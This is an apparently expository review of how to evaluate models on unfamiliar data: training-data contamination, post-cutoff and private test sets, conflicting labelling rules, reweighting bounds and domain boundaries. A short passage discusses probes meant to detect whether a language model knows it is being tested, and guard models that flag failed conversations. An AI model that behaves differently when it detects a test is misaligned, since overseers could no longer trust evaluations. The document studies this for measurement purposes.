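- **Union of single additions.** Train six guard models, each on the original data plus one of the other six kinds of failure. Count a conversation as caught if any of the six models flags it.
- **All but one.** Train one guard model on the original data plus all six other kinds.

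If failure i resembles failure j, both approaches can benefit, because both train on j. Only the all-but-one model can combine what it learns from several kinds of failure. If it catches more than the union, combining them has helped beyond what the similarity between individual pairs can explain.

The table gives averages over the seven kinds of failure, calculated from Feng and colleagues' results.

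| Base model | Original training data | Union of single additions | All but one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 34.3% | 36.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 47.0% | 51.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 49.4% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 32.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 42.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 42.3% | 41.9% |
| Mean | 26.6% | 41.3% | 42.2% |

On average, the union accounts for 14.7 of the 15.6 points gained. Feng and colleagues conclude that more varied data help with some kinds of failure, but not reliably.

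However, the comparison favours the union. Each of its six models may flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they may flag up to 6%, while the all-but-one model is limited to 1%. The higher limit could matter a lot, because raising it from 1% to 2% increased the original Gemma 2 9B model's average over all eight test sets from 38.8% to 44.1%. Variety may therefore help more than it appears to in the table. A fairer comparison would tighten the six thresholds until the union flagged only 1%.

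### Closed models and data from after the cutoff

An outside evaluator can't remove a domain from a closed model's training data, or even check whether it was there. Inferring this from the model's behaviour is unreliable. Shi, Xiang and colleagues tested 18 methods for detecting whether a model had trained on a text, and the best had an average AUROC of only 0.68, even with access to the model's token probabilities. Evaluators can also reword the test questions and see whether the score falls. But *CleanScore* (2026) warns that a score that doesn't fall mainly rules out an advantage from the exact wording.

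The most common alternative is to use data from after the model's training cutoff. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) has 25 tasks built from biomedical studies first published between July and September 2026. The latest cutoff among the eight models tested was June 2026. In each task, an agent gets a research question, must find and analyse public data, and passes if its result agrees with the published one.

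A model can predict a paper's findings even if the paper is too recent to be in its training data. Li, Karim and Gensbigler gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions of 2,131 such papers. It reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, but it correctly predicted the direction and significance of 83% of those that weren't null. Always predicting an effect and guessing its direction would succeed about half the time. They screened out findings that the model had predicted, then ran every task both with and without data and tools. The eight models they tested still passed 24% to 51% of the tasks without them, compared with 56% to 95% when they could analyse data. This control is worth copying because without it an evaluator could mistake a good guess for a successful analysis.

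Test data published after a model's cutoff date isn't guaranteed to be new to the model either. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) points out that the cutoff usually describes the pretraining data, and that developers can add later material in post-training. It is therefore safer to use test data published after the model's release. The separation between training and test data is still temporary, and for *BioStudyBench* it ends once models have cutoffs after September 2026.

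Comparisons of scores on material from before and after a model's training cutoff give mixed evidence of contamination. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a forecasting study, found that models were 5 to 26 points more accurate on questions whose outcomes were known before their cutoff. This is expected, since models can recall outcomes they saw in training. In *ORQA* (2026), which tests professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did as well or better on later material, though GPT-5.4 had only three later questions. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models scored lower on medical cases from after their cutoff, by at most 4%. Contamination could explain this drop, but so could changes in medical practice after the cutoff.

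Later data may also come from a familiar domain. A blood-pressure study from August 2026 may be very similar to one from 2024. An evaluator who wants both recent and unfamiliar data has to choose the domain as well as the date.

### Private test sets

Public test sets don't stay unseen for long. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks in this popular benchmark of software bugs. Keeping the tasks private prevents this exposure.

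Many benchmarks publish one part and keep the rest private, which allows a simple comparison:

gap = public score − private score.

*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, has 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. Models' public scores minus their private scores ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points, and most models did better on the public tasks. The paper treats this as a reason to look further, not as proof of contamination. With 500 tasks in each part, a single model's gap has a standard error of up to about 3 points, and the public tasks may also be easier. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, models scored 3.8 points lower on the 30 public questions than on the 112 private ones, which contamination can't explain. Comparing gaps across models is more informative than looking at one gap alone, because any difference in difficulty affects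 all the models.

A gap of zero between public and private scores can also be misleading. In *GIM* (2026), which combines several kinds of reasoning, the two scores correlated at about 0.97 across 47 model configurations, with no sign that any model did unusually well on the public part. This is good evidence that the models had not memorised the answers. But on MuSR, training on one half raised scores on both halves equally. If developers train on a benchmark's public tasks, or on imitations of them, the private score can rise as much as the public one, and the gap will stay small.

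Testing a closed model on private tasks also means sending them to the company that operates it. ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, calls tasks shared this way "semi-private". Companies agree with ARC Prize not to keep the data, and it publishes a new version of the benchmark about once a year. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* lists 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private environments in the 2026 version, with only overall scores available for the semi-private and fully private groups.

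*LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues that when a test is secret, outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes or find out why a score changed, and developers can still test many versions privately and publish only the best result. For a held-out-domain test, outsiders also can't judge how different the private domain is from public data. The organisers could help by publishing a description of the domain and its measured distance from that data.

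### Open models as stand-ins

An evaluator can also run the controlled experiment on a smaller open model and assume that the closed one behaves similarly. Feng and colleagues did this by training their own guard models, and Spiesberger and colleagues by searching Olmo 3's data. Such experiments can show that an effect exists, but its size may differ in a closed model. For example, Spiesberger and colleagues studied models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they expect larger corpora to contain more duplicates.

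Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) use evidence from open models to argue that their benchmark, *OODBench*, is also new to closed ones. The task is to decide whether an image contains a given object, which is often inconspicuous or looks unusual. They searched the open models' training data for matching image-object pairs, and counted the benchmark as new to a model if the overlap was very likely below 5%. For closed models, they showed only that accuracy falls by about as much as it does for open models.

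That doesn't show that the images are new to the closed models. Lin and colleagues selected images in which two other models had trouble recognising the object, so the images may simply be hard. A small object in the background can be hard to recognise even if the photograph was in the training data.

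## What else can make a shift misleading?

A lower score on held-out data may have little to do with unfamiliar text, even if the data are entirely new to the model. Two datasets often differ in their labelling rules, as well as in topic, length, format and class balance. Different labelling rules are easy to overlook, and they can lower a score even when the text is identical.

### Two sets of rules for the same sentence

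*Label Unification for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Cybersecurity NER* (Jalocha, Schmidt and Michelsen, 2025) studied four datasets for finding names and terms in reports about cyberattacks. Some sentences occur in more than one dataset. One of them, "APT32 actors continue to deliver the malicious attachments via spear-phishing emails", is labeled differently in two of the datasets.

| Phrase | Label in dataset A | Label in dataset B |
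|---|---|---|
| APT32 | Organization | Organization |
| malicious attachments | Malware | None |
| spear-phishing | Vulnerability | None |

Suppose a model has learned A's rules perfectly, so it marks all three phrases. By B's labels, one is right and two are false alarms. The precision is 1/3, the recall is 1, and

F1 = 2 · (1/3) · 1 / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5.

A model that had learned B's rules perfectly would also score 0.5 on A, because it would find only one of the three phrases. If every sentence were like this one, each model would score 1.0 on its own dataset and 0.5 on the other. A model could score higher on the other dataset only by breaking the rules it was trained on.

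The target drop doesn't show the problem. A model trained on B scores 100% on B, so the 50-point drop looks like a failure to transfer.

Jalocha and colleagues converted the four datasets to a common set of labels before comparing them, but many disagreements remained. The labels in the AttackER dataset cover general phrases such as "the malware", while those in CyNER mostly cover names such as "Riltok". RoBERTa models averaged an F1 of 64.0% on the dataset they were trained on and 30.9% on the others. When the models only had to find the right phrase and not its type, the averages were 71.5% and 48.3%, so the gap shrank from 33 to 23 points. Some of the type errors were probably ordinary mistakes, so the 10-point difference isn't an exact measure of the effect of different labeling rules.

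Training on all four datasets together lowered F1 on each by 6 to 11 points compared with training on that dataset alone. Conflicting labels are a likely reason, though Jalocha and colleagues say other effects of training may have contributed.

Converting labels can also create such differences, as it did in BOSS. Some hate-speech datasets have a separate label for posts that are merely offensive. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) counts all of these posts as hate. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) counts an offensive tweet as hate only if at least one annotator called it hateful, and leaves out the other offensive tweets. Tweets that most annotators called offensive still make up 69.8% of the hate examples in that version of the dataset, so a model's score on it depends heavily on how the labels were converted.

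### Matching, relabelling and changing one thing at a time

The easiest remedy is to compare subsets that match on measurable properties. Class balance is a good one to match because F1 depends on it. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of 1,000 fake news articles and wrongly flags 3% of real ones. With 1,000 real articles in the test, its F1 is 96%. With 10,000, there are ten times as many false alarms and F1 falls to 84%, although the classifier is as good as before at recognising each kind of article.

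Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found a large effect of class balance in a popular collection of real and fake news. A simple linear classifier's F1 fell from 99.1% to 80.7% on new topics. Verma then restored the original class balance by keeping all the fake articles in the test and repeatedly drawing random samples of the real ones. F1 rose to 94.3%, so the change in balance accounted for about 14 of the 18 points lost. For DistilBERT, a small pretrained model, F1 was only 68.9% even with the original balance, so restoring the balance doesn't always eliminate the loss.

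Verma's "decisive test" applied the classifiers to LIAR, a collection of short political claims, where their AUROC was 0.54 to 0.57. But LIAR differs from the original collection in almost every way, including how it is labelled. The original labels depend on which outlet published an article, while LIAR's depend on a fact-checker's verdict on a single claim. The result is good evidence that the classifiers hadn't learned to recognise false statements, but it doesn't show how much worse they would do on articles from new outlets.

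Matching works only where the domains overlap. Researchers can match long tweets with short reviews, but they can't match tweets with novels.

When labelling rules differ between domains, people can relabel a sample from both under one set of guidelines. In *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of hate speech in German reader comments, relabelling changed 201 labels in a test set of 1,592 comments. A model that agreed with every new label would have scored 87% on the old ones. The problem was more extreme in *SULAND v2* (2026), a dataset of landmine images, where the original test data from the new domain had two class labels swapped. This error caused most of the apparent drop in performance.

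Mismatched labels are often only part of the problem, though. Chakraborty et al. (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, rescored object detectors without penalizing mismatched label names. Scores rose consistently but only a little, and detectors transferred to driving scenes still did badly.

The best design changes one factor and keeps the rest the same. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, did this for SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They collected new passages from four sources, matched their lengths to the original passages, and had crowdworkers write questions under nearly the same instructions as before. One source was Wikipedia itself, which served as a control. Scores on the new Wikipedia questions differed from scores on the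 original questions by only 1.5 points on average, so the new round of data collection had little effect.

| Source of the passages | Average F1 points lost by models | Average F1 points lost by people |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The people tested were researchers who had first practised on 500 SQuAD examples with feedback, so they had also learned the original dataset's conventions. Their scores fell only slightly, which suggests that different conventions or harder questions explain at most a few points of the drop in the models' scores. The models date from 2020 or earlier, so the size of their drop is of historical interest, but the study design is still worth copying.

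When two factors always occur together in the available data, researchers have to construct the missing combinations. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes meant to detect whether a language model "knows" it is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests, which also differ in format. Devbunova added opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which look like casual chat, and chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions. Devbunova also sampled chat requests to match the lengths of the benchmark questions, so that the probe could not use length.

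| Share classified as a test | Benchmark questions | Benchmark dialogue | Chat requests | Rewritten chat requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual probe | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Probe trained on all four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had evidently learned to recognise the format. Rewriting the chat requests in an academic tone, without the benchmark format, had almost no effect. The second probe was trained on examples from all four groups, so it could have learned to tell those particular sources apart. Devbunova therefore goes too far in concluding that it learned the real difference between tests and ordinary use. Testing it on a fifth source would be more informative.

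### Differences that nobody measured

Matching can only remove differences that researchers have measured. The same is true of reweighting, a common way to estimate how a classifier will do in a domain without labels. Suppose researchers have labelled comments from Reddit and unlabelled ones from Gab, another social network. They give each Reddit comment the weight

α = (frequency of such comments on Gab) / (frequency of such comments on Reddit)

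and take a weighted average of the classifier's errors. If long comments are twice as common on Gab, each long Reddit comment counts double. But "such comments" means comments with the same measured features, and Gab users may differ in other ways that affect the errors.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, calculate how much these omitted variables could matter. Some lie outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it. Others are visible to a reader but get lost when a model turns the text into numbers. The worst case is

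worst-case loss = adjusted loss + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

The loss can be the error rate or another measure of how wrong the model is. The adjusted loss combines reweighting with a second model that predicts the loss from the measured features. The other symbols mean the following.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| σ | Typical error when predicting the loss from the measured features | Data |
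| ν | Square root of the average of α², which is 1 if the domains look identical and grows as they diverge | Data |
| C_Y | C_Y² is the share of the unexplained variation in the loss that the omitted variables would explain | Assumption |
| C_D | C_D² is the proportion by which ν² would rise if the weights included the omitted variables | Assumption |
| ρ | How strongly the omitted variables' effects on the loss and on the weights are related, from 0 to 1 | Assumption |

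The omitted variables matter only if they differ between the domains and also affect the loss, which is why the formula multiplies C_D by C_Y. Suppose the adjusted error rate is 20%, σ is 0.4 and ν is 1.2. If the product ρ · C_Y · C_D is 0.1, the worst case is 24.8%. If it is 0.3, the worst case is 34.4%. To choose a plausible value, researchers can hide some of the features they have and calculate the effect. If they have labels from the new domain, they can instead raise the product until the worst case equals the actual loss, which shows how strong the omitted variables must have been.

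Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael used the second approach to study GPT-4.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on two altered versions, one that changes only surface details such as the numbers and one that changes the logic of the solution. On both versions, the usual adjustment made GPT-4.1 look better than it was. The omitted variables had to be much stronger to explain the result on the version with new logic. Part of the reason is that older models such as BERT represented the original problems and those with new logic almost identically, so weights based on their representations could hardly correct for the difference. The researchers also expected GPT-4.1 to have been trained on MATH, so one omitted variable may be whether it had seen a problem before.

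In one experiment, researchers trained small models to minimise the worst-case loss instead of the usual adjusted loss. They computed artificial labels for Amazon reviews from ten known features and hid some of those features from the model. Minimising the worst-case loss helped more when the hidden features mattered more.

With real labels, performance in the new domain first improved and then got worse as the researchers raised the product, which represents the assumed strength of the omitted variables. The best value was about 0.8 for a dataset of emotional sentences, where the domains differed in what the writers had intended. It was only about 0.06 for hate speech on Reddit and Gab, perhaps because the dataset's creators had chosen Reddit forums with users like Gab's. But finding the best value required labels from the new domain, so someone without them could easily be too pessimistic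 and end up with a worse model.

The method also assumes that every combination of text and omitted variables in the new domain could occur in the old one. This assumption fails if one team labelled all the Reddit comments and another team with different rules labelled all the Gab comments, so the formula can't replace a relabelled sample.

### Where does one domain end?

A leave-one-domain-out test needs boundaries between domains, and people often disagree about where to draw them. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) hired 12 annotators to label the genre and topic of sentences and of five-sentence passages. Three people labelled each text. The table gives their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

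| Text | Genre, 11 options | Topic, 10 options | Topic, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Five-sentence passages | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

All three annotators labelled "Is that all that's left?" as conversation, but it came from a work of fiction. More context made genres easier to recognise, but agreement on the 100 detailed topics was low with or without it.

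Many researchers treat each source as a domain, which makes the boundaries reproducible. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* that this is also common for pretraining data. But two sources can contain very similar text, and the test is then too easy if only one of them is held out. This happened when Fomin held out only one of two datasets of direct requests for harmful content.

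*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) examined more than 700 tests on materials that were supposedly unlike the training data. In the tests where models did well, most of the test materials lay within the range of the training data, so good scores on those tests are weak evidence that the models work on materials outside that range.

Checking for copies isn't enough to rule out overlap between training and test data. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a test that held out whole families of examples, with no family or exact text appearing on both sides of the split. But all 114,321 test examples were built on phrases that also occurred in training, and the phrase determined the label. The researchers had recorded this overlap in a file, but nobody had read that entry. *Towards Automatic Evolution Tree Generation from Citation Graphs* (2026) reports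 a more reassuring check for a leave-one-domain-out test on research papers, where no two domains shared more than three papers, but notes that different papers can still be about nearly the same thing.

Very narrow domains create the opposite problem, because each contains too few examples. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) divided 500 examples per task among about 15 domains. The typical 95% confidence interval for one domain was ±12.7 points, while the difference between the best and worst domains was only 20.3 points. The paper rightly omits the scores for individual domains.

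Researchers should base domain boundaries on how people will use the model, and fix them before seeing any scores. If it isn't clear how different new domains will be, they can run the test once with narrow domains and once with broad ones, as Fomin did, and report both results.

### Does a result on one test set hold for others?

A model that does well on one unseen dataset may do badly on the next, so a claim of robustness can depend a lot on the choice of test set. By 2023, some popular test sets had become too easy to show much. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, collected 101 pairs of training and test sets from recent papers and fine-tuned 19 models, now old, on the training sets. For 14 of the pairs, at least one model had over 90% accuracy on the original test and lost no more than 3% on the new one. Other test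 sets were still hard. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best score was 97.9% on one test set and 49.6% on the hardest part of another.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that does unusually well on one new test set also does unusually well on others. Using the same inference task, they fine-tuned models from two open families, OPT and OLMo2, on either MNLI or SNLI. They tested each model on the other dataset and on six more. Because annotation rules differ between the datasets, they removed examples where the first sentence neither supports nor contradicts the second. That left two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model in each family after training on 128 examples.

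| Test set | OPT-30B, trained on MNLI | OLMo2-32B, trained on MNLI | OPT-30B, trained on SNLI | OLMo2-32B, trained on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 89.0% (in-domain) | 87.4% (in-domain) | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SNLI | 86.8% | 81.8% | 96.1% (in-domain) | 98.0% (in-domain) |
| WNLI | 50.7% | 68.2% | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| SciTail | 74.7% | 53.7% | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 71.2% | 69.2% | 70.7% | 70.9% |
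| HANS | 59.3% | 61.5% | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 68.3% | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| PAWS | 48.6% | 66.9% | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT would appear far more robust to someone who tested only on SciTail, which consists of science questions, and less robust to someone who used only PAWS, a set of deliberately confusing paraphrases.

Comparing final scores doesn't settle the question, because a better model tends to do better on everything. Boglioni and colleagues therefore followed each model during fine-tuning and calculated partial correlations, which remove the effect of in-domain performance:

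1. Save the model at several points during fine-tuning.
2. Measure the accuracy of each saved version on the in-domain test and on all the other test sets.
3. For each of the other test sets, fit a curve that predicts its accuracy from in-domain accuracy.
4. Subtract the predicted accuracy from the actual accuracy. The result, called the residual, is similar to effective robustness.
5. Calculate the correlation between the residuals of two test sets.

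Here is an invented example with four saved versions and a straight line as the curve. Predicted accuracies are in brackets.

| In-domain accuracy | Test set X | Residual | Test set Y | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% (55%) | +2 | 49% (50%) | −1 |
| 70% | 58% (60%) | −2 | 58% (58%) | 0 |
| 80% | 63% (65%) | −2 | 69% (66%) | +3 |
| 90% | 72% (70%) | +2 | 72% (74%) | −2 |

Accuracy on both X and Y rises during training, so the two accuracies have an ordinary correlation of 0.87. But their partial correlation is −0.80, which means the model tends to do worse than expected on Y when it does better than expected on X. Choosing the version that most exceeds its expected accuracy on X would therefore be a poor way to find one that does unusually well on Y.

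The real experiments showed no stable pattern. The partial correlation between the same two test sets could be positive for one model and negative for another. The correlations didn't become consistently stronger in larger models, and they were similar overall whether the models had trained on MNLI or SNLI. Replacing the curves with straight lines made little difference.

Some of this inconsistency may be noise. OPT was close to guessing on WNLI and PAWS, so its residuals there probably reflect chance more than skill. Saved versions from the same training run resemble one another, so strong correlations can more easily arise by chance. The study covers only one task, fine-tuning on at most 128 examples, and models with up to 32 billion parameters. Boglioni and colleagues also couldn't establish whether the models had seen the test sets in pretraining. The results are a good reason to use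 several test sets, but they don't show that robustness never carries over from one to another.

Even the mix of questions within a single benchmark can affect which model looks best. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) found that models tend to succeed or fail on the same groups of prompts. Reweighting those groups changed scores by up to 10% and moved some models by as many as five places in a ranking. They suggest recalculating the scores with many random sets of weights to see whether one model stays ahead.
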